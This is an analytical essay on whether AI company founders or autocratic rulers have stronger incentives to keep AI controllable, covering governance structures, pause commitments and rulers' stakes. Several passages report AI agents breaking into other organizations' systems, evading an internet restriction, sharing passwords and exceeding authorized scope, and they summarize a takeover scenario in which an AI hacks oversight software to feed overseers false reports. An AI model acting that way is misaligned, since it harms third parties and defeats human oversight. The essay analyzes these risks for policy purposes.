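Even a founder who expects to die if things go wrong may think the gamble is worth it. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers an AI technology that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance of extinction every year. People can switch it off at any time, and consumption then stays where it is.

Jones measures the value of a year of life as a multiple, v, of what a person consumes in a year. Continuing to develop AI makes sense as long as the growth rate is higher than the extinction risk multiplied by v. With 10% growth and a 1% extinction risk each year, people should stop when v reaches 10. Jones starts with v at 6. If halving people's consumption hurts them as much as doubling it pleases them, v rises by 0.1 a year as they get richer, so they should stop after 40 years. By then they would be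 about 55 times as rich and would have accepted about a one in three chance of extinction.

The result changes sharply if the value of extra wealth falls faster. If doubling people's consumption pleases them only half as much as halving it hurts, they should stop after four or five years, having accepted a risk of about 4 percent. A founder with $20 billion has little need for more consumption, so by this reasoning she should be cautious. But Jones finds that people would accept much larger risks if AI also helped them live longer, because they would then stand to gain more life rather than more money.

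Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, develops that point in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers only the interests of people already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Someone with 40 years left to live might expect about 1,400 years if AI permanently gave her the death rate of a healthy young adult. If she cared only about expected years of life, she would accept a 97 percent chance of immediate death, since 3 percent of 1,400 years is 42. A cautious or impatient person would accept much less risk. In many of his cases, Bostrom finds it best for developers to reach the capability quickly and then pause before deploying it fully.

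A middle-aged founder has a selfish reason to delay AI, even if it would cure aging. A 43-year-old American man, Amodei's age, has a roughly 0.3 percent chance of dying within a year, so a year's delay would reduce his chance of benefiting from the cure by about that much. If the delay cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.3 percentage points, it would lengthen his expected life. An 80-year-old man, whose annual risk of death is about 6 percent, would need a much larger reduction.

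Amodei has a personal reason to see delay as harmful. Hindustan Times reports that on the day Anthropic listed its shares, he recalled that his father had died of a disease that later became curable. People who are ill today may want AI sooner for the same reason. Others may be content with an ordinary lifespan or care more about their grandchildren, and a founder who risks catastrophe to get AI sooner also accepts that risk on their behalf.

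### Who could order a company to slow down

A founder's fear can change what a company does only if she can overrule people who are less afraid. At Anthropic, one Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. Founder LLC holds the share, and the seven founders decide by majority how to vote it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Their voting power does not shrink if the company issues more shares, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. The arrangement starts to wind down when two or fewer founders or their successors remain.

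This is close to the founder formula's case of a small stake and firm control, except that seven people share the control. Suppose three of them value their fear at $21 billion each and the other four at $1 billion each. The four would be the majority and would want about $1.3 billion of care.

The chief executive normally sets the date of a training run under the board's supervision, without a shareholder vote. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors. Its trustees, who include former US Federal Reserve head Ben Bernanke, are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, but it can replace the directors who supervise him.

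Trustees who own no shares lose no money from a delay, so in principle they should be more willing than investors to demand one. But they depend on the company for information about its models, and thezvi considers the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. thezvi also reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust with the help of employees, many of whom own shares. The founders also influence who fills the remaining board seats. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used an exemption in Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the board's nominating committee.

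Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives all these people legal room to be careful. Its directors must balance its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit against other interests, and Delaware law does not specify how much weight each should get. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that this status does not make directors directly accountable to the public, which was the company's reason for creating the trust. Only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so a hospital that fears an escaped agent can't use it to demand more testing. The status would protect directors who chose a costly pause but would rarely require one.

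OpenAI is a public benefit corporation too, with a nonprofit above it. When the company restructured in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held about 26 percent of it and gained the power to appoint and remove its directors. Delaware's attorney general also required directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions. This is a stronger duty than Anthropic's status imposes. But nearly the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company, so the foundation was largely supervising itself.

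Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI. In the founder formula, someone with no shares loses no money from extra care, so only his fear and his ambition would determine how much care he took. But he does not have a founder's voting control, and his directors dismissed him in November 2023. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that he returned five days later, following pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees who held valuable equity. Two of the directors who had removed him then resigned.

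The directors had a clear legal right to dismiss Altman, but that right helped them little. Anthropic's general counsel assured worried investors at the time that the same thing couldn't happen there. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic about the trust's design, thought it could, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. A founder who ordered a long pause could face the same pressure from employees, and Anthropic's suppliers would still expect to be paid.

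Zuckerberg has the simplest form of control. Some Meta shares carry ten votes each, so in 2025 he held about 61 percent of the votes with roughly 13 percent of the shares. He could order a pause at any time, but if he doesn't think the danger justifies one, his control makes it harder for more worried shareholders to secure it.

### A promise to pause, and its removal

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic was promising to give up money because of the danger, even if competitors carried on. It removed this commitment in February 2026.

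Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains that, under the new version, Anthropic will consider a delay if it leads the race and judges that its progress would materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. It will also publish risk reports every three to six months and try to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* quotes Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, as saying that commitments by one company no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

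Kaplan is arguing that delay increases r. He may be right, and the blog's author accepts the logic despite being highly critical of Anthropic. But the new condition would be hard to meet when a pause mattered most. If two companies were almost level, neither could be confident of leading, so a policy like this one would give neither a reason to stop. Anthropic also knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and its promise was valuable because it would have applied even when stopping was expensive.

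Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it dropped it, but does not claim that the higher valuation caused the change. A pause would certainly have cost more by then. But the founders also had more to lose from a disaster, so their wealth alone doesn't explain why they would want less caution.

### Pauses before and after accidents

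If founders' fear can replace liability, it should lead them to spend money before anything goes wrong. After an embarrassing accident, a company might have good reasons to pause whether or not its founder fears the technology, such as protecting its reputation, avoiding lawsuits or repairing a fault it can no longer ignore. The pause is therefore weak evidence of fear.

Most of the pauses of 2026 came after accidents. On August 18, about a month after tracing the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), it kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until August 28. On September 20 an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused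 all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar response. After Anthropic discovered that Claude had broken into other organizations' systems, it stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both companies lost time in a close race, so the pauses were not merely symbolic. But a company that did not fear human extinction might have done the same after a similar discovery.

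OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of voluntary caution. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28 that the company had dropped the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI acted before this model had harmed any outsider. But it also had commercial reasons to wait, because the summer's accidents had made such a failure much more embarrassing and customers would not have wanted an agent that ignored their limits.

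The strongest example in Anthropic's favor is Mythos. Amodei wrote in October that the company had its first models of this class in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use them. He thinks Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk" of a lead of several months (reported in Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). By October, Anthropic itself said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The delay gave defenders time to prepare but could not keep the capability from spreading.

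Amodei listed nine costly decisions, including the one about Mythos, in reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Others included strict filters against biological weapons, support for a California safety law and a refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi agrees that these decisions cost Anthropic a good deal, but suspects that in several cases other considerations left it little choice. The decisions show that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety, but many of them concern people who might misuse AI, and only some make its systems easier to control.

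Calvin had his own list: Anthropic had agreed to buy about $500 billion of computing power, was using Claude to speed up its own AI research, and had circulated a draft law that would have overridden parts of state AI law. Both lists can be accurate, because a founder who believes in the race to the top would spend heavily on safety and even more on staying ahead.

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for independent evaluators inside the leading companies, an industry-wide slowdown and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. According to thezvi, it told investors in its prospectus that pacing had to happen across the industry, and that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use its models to build better ones. This is consistent with the founder formula, since an industry-wide slowdown reduces p and r together without giving anyone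 the lead. But a company gives up very little by proposing a slowdown that depends on everyone else.

On November 19, the day the shares began trading, Amodei went further and promised that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it needed to be confident that they would stay under human control. He also said it would not give in to business pressure, and he did not make the promise depend on what competitors did. The promise is hard to test, though, because Anthropic decides when it is confident enough. Investors who had read the prospectus also had reason to expect a weaker commitment.

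Amodei also told CNBC that AI had let a company used to driving at 60 miles an hour drive at 200, and that Anthropic might choose 90 and use the rest of its new speed to work on safety. WPXI reports this alongside METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, which would be about 120 miles an hour in Amodei's analogy.

The day before, about 80 researchers, executives and academics had signed a statement that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports their objection that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself beyond human control, yet "races to build it first". The Center for AI Safety, which published the statement, also published the extinction warning that Amodei signed in 2023. The signatories ranged from Nate Soares, who expects superintelligence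 to kill everyone, to entrepreneurs who want AI to advance faster.

The critics are right that Anthropic weakened its most important promise, but their statement is weaker evidence of what the company's founders believe, because people who fear a technology can still race to build it if they trust their competitors even less. Some signatories also had interests of their own, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. Exame notes that the researcher Nathan Lambert found the text too strong to sign, while the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that some organizations agreed privately but feared for their funding or relationships.

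At the end of November, Mynavi News reported that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Critics had said the company would not make this kind of sacrifice, although outsiders can't tell how long the preparations would have taken anyway. At the third quarter's rate, six weeks of revenue was about $8 billion. Even in the very unlikely case that the delay cost Anthropic all of that, a founder with one-seventieth of the shares would bear only about $110 million. A year's delay would be a harder test, because Anthropic would have to find $70.7 billion for its suppliers while its competitors released better models.

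## Rulers who would lose power or life

A founder whose caution cost her company its lead would probably still retire rich. A dictator who relied on AI systems to stay in power might not survive their failure, so he seems to have a stronger reason than any company to keep them controllable. The argument runs as follows:

1. A ruler who uses AI to run his police and armed forces falls if it stops obeying.
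2. He bears that loss himself, because he can lose his office, his liberty or his life.
3. He cannot spread the risk over many countries, insure against it or escape it through bankruptcy.
4. He therefore has a stronger reason than a company to spend money and time on keeping AI controllable.

### Why dictators might fear AI

The historian Yuval Noah Harari gives a version of this argument in his book *Nexus* (2024) and in an interview, Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*. He points out that no democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor or a Soviet premier, but all of them had to fear their own subordinates. An AI system that controlled what a ruler knew and whom his police arrested would be an unusually powerful subordinate. In the book, Harari imagines a security system that warns a dictator that his defense minister is about to kill him, and asks for permission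 to kill the minister first. The dictator dies if he refuses and the warning is true, but if he agrees and it is false, he has removed one of the few people who could have stopped the system.

Harari also thinks an AI system could take over a dictatorship more easily than a democracy. A system that manipulated an American president would still face Congress, the courts, state governors and the press. In a dictatorship, it might need to manipulate only one suspicious man. Harari calls dictators "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield", as quoted in SuperSummary's study guide to his book *Nexus*. So a dictator could have a strong motive to keep AI under control and still be bad at it.

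The comparison with democracies is less convincing if an AI system can seize power without persuading any politicians. The researcher Carl Shulman told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, that the decisive step might be hacking the software that monitors and restricts AI systems. People would keep receiving good reports while the systems took control of factories and weapons, so Congress would not know there was an attack to resist.

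Shulman thinks the United States, the European Union, Russia and China obviously share an interest in preventing AI from overthrowing every human government. He fears that they might build robot armies anyway, because a country without one would be helpless against a country that had one. Elected leaders would also lose their offices in an AI takeover, so if dictators have a special reason to be careful, it must be that they usually lose more when they fall.

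### What happens to rulers who fall

According to *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (Debs and Goemans, 2010), democratic leaders fare relatively well after losing office. Dictators' fates vary much more, as they did after the Arab uprisings of 2011. Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia fled to Saudi Arabia, Egypt detained Hosni Mubarak for several years, and rebels killed Muammar Gaddafi of Libya. Ali Abdullah Saleh of Yemen gave up the presidency in return for immunity, but his former allies killed him in 2017.

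The care model can show how strong this motive might be. Suppose a ruler would spend $5 trillion of public money, somewhat more than China's main annual government budget, to avoid certain removal. With the same odds as in the earlier examples, he would spend $9 billion on care, compared with $1 billion for a company with $200 billion at stake. Like the founder with a small stake in her company, the ruler can afford to act on his fear because other people pay for most of the care.

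However, exile can give a ruler a kind of insurance. Kubota, Hidaka and Yukawa (2022), in *The Post-Exile Fate of Leaders*, found that leaders' lives after exile varied widely and that exile does not generally work as a punishment. The Ugandan dictator Idi Amin fled in 1979 and lived comfortably in Saudi Arabia until his death. Krcmaric contrasts him with Gaddafi, who fought to the death although several states had offered him sanctuary.

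Suppose the ruler with $5 trillion at stake thinks he has an 80 percent chance of a comfortable exile if he loses power, and that exile would be a fifth as bad as death. His expected loss drops to $1.8 trillion, and he now wants only $5 billion spent on care. Exile is less useful if the AI system also controls the airports he would need to escape, and it offers no protection against human extinction.

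### How much rulers depend on AI

A ruler whose AI systems stop obeying him falls only if he has nobody else to enforce his orders. Some governments, such as Iran's, are still far from that position. Iran's rulers installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but women kept defying it, and millions of people joined protests in January 2026. According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026), the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias. The death toll may have exceeded 30,000. If the cameras had stopped working, the rulers would have lost a convenient way of punishing women but would still have had armed men to enforce their orders.

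Rulers might replace soldiers with AI-controlled weapons because soldiers can refuse orders. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. AI-controlled weapons could remove this danger for a ruler, but he would then depend on the people, or the AI, controlling the software.

He could reduce that dependence by dividing his forces, as dictators have long done. Saudi Arabia, for example, keeps its national guard separate from its army. A ruler could buy AI systems from different suppliers and keep some human guards, but this might fail if the systems shared a flaw or worked together. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents found a way to exchange passwords and techniques while working on separate tasks.

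### A ruler's stake in the national economy

Even a disaster that left the ruler in office could cost him tax revenue. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, call a ruler's stake in that revenue "encompassing." A bandit who passes through a village once has no reason to leave anything behind. If he settles there and takes part of every harvest, he gains from larger harvests, so he limits his theft and pays for things that make the village more productive.

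How much a ruler spends on protection depends on his share of national income. A ruler who collects half of any increase in that income would keep spending on a flood defense until another dollar protected only two dollars of income, since he gets one of them. The public would benefit from further spending, until another dollar protected only one dollar of income.

The $5 trillion failure works the same way. If the ruler took half of national income and all the damage fell on his own country, he would lose $2.5 trillion. He would want about $6.1 billion of care if he paid for it out of his revenue. If the care were a delay that reduced everybody's income, he would bear half of its cost as well as half of the harm, so he would want the full $9 billion that is best for society.

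An AI disaster could easily cross borders, and the ruler would lose little from damage abroad. If half of the $5 trillion in damage fell on other countries, he would lose $1.25 trillion in tax revenue and would spend $4 billion of his revenue on care. A company with $1.5 trillion at stake would spend about $4.5 billion if it always had to pay for the damage, so the ruler's interest in tax revenue would not make him more careful than the richest developers.

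It would not make him more careful than an elected government either. McGuire and Olson prove that a democratic majority that earns income in the market takes less from everyone else than an autocrat would, because its members also lose market income when the economy shrinks. Suppose the majority earns 60 percent of all income and taxes everyone at 25 percent for its own benefit. It keeps 45 percent of national income after tax and collects another 25 percent in taxes, so it bears 70 percent of any fall in national income, compared with 50 percent for the ruler in the example.

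### Harm that does not threaten the ruler

A ruler can lose almost nothing personally from a terrible accident, as long as it does not threaten his position, so his personal loss does not grow steadily with the harm.

On September 29, 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a secret Soviet plant that made plutonium for nuclear weapons. The tank's cooling system had failed, and the waste had heated up, dried out and become explosive. The accident is named after the nearby town of Kyshtym because the closed city next to the plant did not appear on maps. The cloud contaminated roughly 20,000 square kilometers, where about 270,000 people lived. Officials moved around 1,000 people out of the nearest villages within ten days but took up to two years to move about 10,000 others. The Soviet government did not publicly admit to the accident until 1989.

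A warning would have helped people nearby avoid contaminated food, but it would also have revealed the plant and its failure. Secrecy protected the weapons program, which mattered to Soviet leaders, and harmed people who could not vote them out. Nikita Khrushchev, who led the country, stayed in power for another seven years, until his colleagues removed him for other reasons.

Democratic governments also conceal information about nuclear accidents. Less than two weeks after the Kyshtym explosion, a reactor caught fire at Windscale in England. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan suppressed the full report, partly to protect nuclear cooperation with the United States. But the public knew about the fire within days, and the government banned the sale of milk from nearby farms. Kyshtym therefore suggests that a secure dictatorship can ignore victims for decades, not that only dictatorships conceal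 accidents.

The ruler's loss also has an upper limit. Once he expects to lose his power and his life, further harm to others does not add to his loss. In March 1945, with defeat certain, Adolf Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's remaining factories, bridges and power supplies. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, helped to prevent much of it. A judgment-proof company likewise has no financial reason to contain a disaster that will bankrupt it anyway. A ruler may care a lot about preventing a revolt by his AI-controlled forces but very little about protecting other people if one happens.

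### Rulers who expect to fall anyway

Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, argues that only a secure autocrat has this long-term interest in his country. An autocrat who expects his rule to end soon gains more by seizing whatever he can.

A ruler's care for AI systems should depend on his security in the same way. Let q be the probability that a coup, revolt or invasion will remove him even if his AI systems work perfectly. Better AI safety then protects only a fraction 1 − q of his stake. The table shows how much care the ruler who would spend $5 trillion to stay in power would want, assuming the dangers are unrelated. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

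| Chance that he falls anyway | Amount he acts as if he had at stake | Care wanted | Probability that AI fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5,000 | 9 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2,500 | 6.1 | 0.28% |
| 90% | 500 | 2.2 | 0.63% |
| 99% | 50 | 0 | 2% |

AI systems could be even more tempting to a ruler if they might save him. Suppose he has a 60 percent chance of losing power this year, and a poorly tested AI police force would cut this to 30 percent but add a 10 percent chance of loss of control. His total risk would fall from 60 to 37 percent, so he would use it. He would accept any chance of loss of control below about 43 percent. A secure ruler whose risk of losing power would fall only from 2 to 1 percent should refuse the same system, because it would raise his total risk to about 11 percent.

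The temptation could continue after the system started to misbehave. A leader may keep fighting a losing war that a well-informed public would end, because he would lose office if he ended it. Downs and Rocke (1994) call this "gambling for resurrection" in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*. A ruler with unreliable AI police could similarly keep them running because he would have no protection if he switched them off.

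Downs and Rocke's model concerns leaders who answer to a constituency, so elected leaders can gamble too. But Debs and Goemans find that leaders make concessions more readily when losing office would bring them less punishment. A ruler who fears prison or death if he loses power therefore has a reason to test his AI systems thoroughly while he is secure, and a reason to gamble on untested ones once his position is in danger.

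Foreign rivals can create the same pressure. Shulman suggests that a country one or two years ahead in AI could wait before building dangerous robot armies, but might take the risk if its rivals were close behind. He told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, that two years instead of two months to make AI safe could make an enormous difference. But a ruler who expected to lose a war within months would see little benefit in using those two years.

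Shulman also thinks an escaped AI system might offer advanced technology to countries that had fallen behind, such as North Korea, in return for computers and factories. Patel doubted that any government would be foolish enough to accept. Shulman replied that the system could make persuasive promises and warn each government that another might take the deal first. It might also threaten to kill individual leaders who refused. Fear for his life could therefore lead a ruler to surrender to an AI system, even if it had earlier made him careful.

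### Bad news that never reaches the top

A ruler decides how much care to take based on what his officials tell him. If the ruler with $5 trillion at stake believed the risk was a tenth of its real size, he would spend $2.2 billion on care instead of $9 billion. The real probability of failure would then be 0.63 percent, the same as for a well-informed ruler with a 90 percent chance of falling from power anyway.

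Officials often have reasons to mislead a ruler. Anastasopoulos and Lian explain that local officials in China may hide incidents when leaders demand stability, and may exaggerate threats to look loyal when leaders demand vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems also gain by overstating how reliable those systems are.

Some officials use the technology for their own purposes. During the Covid pandemic, China gave people a health code whose color determined whether they could travel. In 2022, people who could not get their money out of rural banks in Henan province planned to protest. Local officials reportedly turned their codes red to keep them away. The software seems to have worked as designed, but the officials used it to protect themselves from a scandal.

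Honest officials could also miss a real failure among false alarms. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a system that is 99 percent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It would flag about 10,000 innocent people. An equally accurate monitor that checked a million actions by AI agents, ten of them dangerous, would raise about as many false alarms. Officials who had investigated thousands of harmless alerts might well ignore the next one, especially if reporting a failure could end their careers.

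The people around a ruler may not share his interest in keeping power. Kaire (2026), in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, suggests that the American raid that removed Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 may have given regime insiders a chance to gain influence. An official who expected to do well under the next ruler would lose little if the current ruler's AI systems failed.

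Companies have similar problems. OpenAI's staff saw a warning in June 2026 and let the test continue. But Hugging Face did not need OpenAI's permission to announce that it had been attacked. In an autocracy, the victim of a government AI system might be too frightened to report an attack, and the ruler might never hear about it.

### Obedience to one person

Even a well-informed and secure ruler might want AI systems that would obey an order to fire on a crowd. An AI army that followed such an order would be acting within its authorization, so no loss of control would have occurred by the definition used here. But this kind of control would make everyone else less safe, because the ruler's subjects would lose the protection they get from soldiers who refuse to shoot.

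A ruler's private control could also make the systems less secure. If he distrusted his generals, he might ask engineers for a secret override that only he could use. But the engineers would know about it, and a foreign spy or a capable AI system might find it. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed how a programmer could hide such a back door from anyone reading the program's source code.

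In *Nexus*, Harari describes a further difficulty for dictatorships, which often promise in public what they forbid in practice. Russia's constitution guarantees freedom of speech, for example, but people who criticize the government can go to prison. Engineers would have to train an AI system to follow the regime's unwritten rules instead of its published laws, without anyone stating those rules too openly. Deccan Herald's review of the book notes that a surveillance system built for total control could be powerful enough to act against the autocrat himself.

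### What China has said and done

China is the most important test of the argument because it is an autocracy with some of the world's best AI developers. Its leaders often talk about control. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden, then the US president, agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities and had to be "safe, reliable and controllable". He called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of danger early and respond to emergencies.

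However, "controllable" can have another meaning in Chinese policy. At the same meeting, Xi called for basic AI hardware and software that were "independent and controllable". Chinese officials use this phrase for technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers, which can include a chip running an AI system that nobody can stop.

Chinese cybersecurity bodies published the second version of an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. The framework, which is guidance rather than law, includes loss of control among the dangers of advanced AI and recommends that humans keep ultimate control. Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 commit the state to supporting AI research, improving the monitoring of AI risks and strengthening safety supervision. The amendments do not require developers to pass any particular test to show that they can stop their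 systems.

China's rules on political content are older and more exact. Since March 2022, large platforms whose recommendation systems could influence public opinion or "social mobilization" have had to file details of those systems with the state and update the filings after changes, as Anastasopoulos and Lian describe. Under a national standard for generative AI that took effect in November 2025, developers should keep at least 2,000 test questions, and their models should refuse at least 95 percent of a list of forbidden questions. Many of the forbidden subjects are political, such as calls to overthrow the state.

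The argument about rulers predicts this pattern, since the most detailed rules deal with threats to the regime. But the Communist Party censored newspapers and websites long before anybody worried about escaped AI agents, so it would probably have written much the same content rules if it had never considered loss of control.

Xi may also want control over AI companies for reasons largely unrelated to safety. Kaire notes that one of Xi's closest allies leads the Central Science and Technology Commission, which oversees the sector. He also notes that the state has promoted companies aligned with Xi's priorities and disciplined more independent entrepreneurs. New business leaders who owed their success to Xi could support him against established members of the elite. Kaire says nobody yet knows how far this will go.

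Other Chinese policies suggest that the government values speed as much as caution. In August 2025 it set a target of more than 70 percent adoption for AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It also encourages companies to publish their models' weights, although nobody can shut down the copies that other people then run. A ruler who feared every loss of control would hesitate to do this, but one who feared only for his own position might accept it, since many of those copies run abroad and none controls his army.

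Official statements are even weaker evidence because democratic governments make similar ones. In November 2023, China, the United States, Britain and other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions problems of control among the risks of the most capable AI. Not all autocrats emphasize caution. In 2017 Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, gave a reason to hurry when he told students that whoever became the leader in AI would rule the world.

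A better test would compare how carefully a dictatorship handles the AI in its police and armed forces with how carefully it handles equally dangerous AI that could harm only other people. If the ruler is motivated by fear of losing power, the police and military AI should get much more testing. Researchers could also check whether a ruler's care changes as he becomes more or less secure. But the information needed for the first comparison is mostly secret, and Xi has led China throughout the development of modern AI, so there are few changes of leadership to study.

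### Who has the most to lose from each failure

A ruler can have less reason than an AI developer to prevent ordinary accidents. If one developer's agents did $10 billion of damage to other companies, a dictator would lose little unless the victims included his own state. The developer would lose far more if victims sued or customers left.

A ruler might care even more than universal owners about the $5 trillion failure if weeks without electricity and transport could start a revolution. But he might also be confident that his police would prevent one. Universal owners still depend on fund managers to act for them.

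A ruler's incentive to keep AI controllable is most clearly stronger than a company's when the failure would be a revolt by his own AI-run police and armed forces. Even then, the incentive works only if he is secure in power, hears the truth and can't escape into comfortable exile.

A ruler would lose his life and everything he owns in an extinction, just as a founder would. He can order a whole country's developers to stop, but he may be further from the technical evidence than a founder and slower to believe it. He may also be older. Xi is 73 and Putin is 74, and in September 2025 a live microphone at a parade in Beijing picked them up talking about organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. If AI could cure aging, an American man of 73 who cared only about his own lifespan would want a year's delay only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 3 percentage points,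 ten times the figure for a man of Amodei's age.

| Failure | Company | Universal owner | Founder | Ruler | Strongest incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion of damage to other companies | Up to $10 billion in damages, plus lost customers | Part of the damage, less any compensation her companies receive | A small part of her fortune and some of her reputation | Almost nothing | Company, if victims sue or customers leave |
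| $5 trillion of economy-wide damage | At most its own value, up to $1.5 trillion | About $4.5 trillion for all such owners together | Most of her fortune | Tax revenue, and his office if there is a revolt | Universal owner, if fund managers act for her |
| AI-run police and armed forces stop obeying | At most its own value | Shares in companies that depend on that country | Her shares, and her safety if she lives there | His power, and perhaps his liberty or life | Ruler, if he is secure and well informed |
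| Human extinction | Everything | Her savings and her life | Her company and her life | His power and his life | Founder or ruler, if they believe in the danger |
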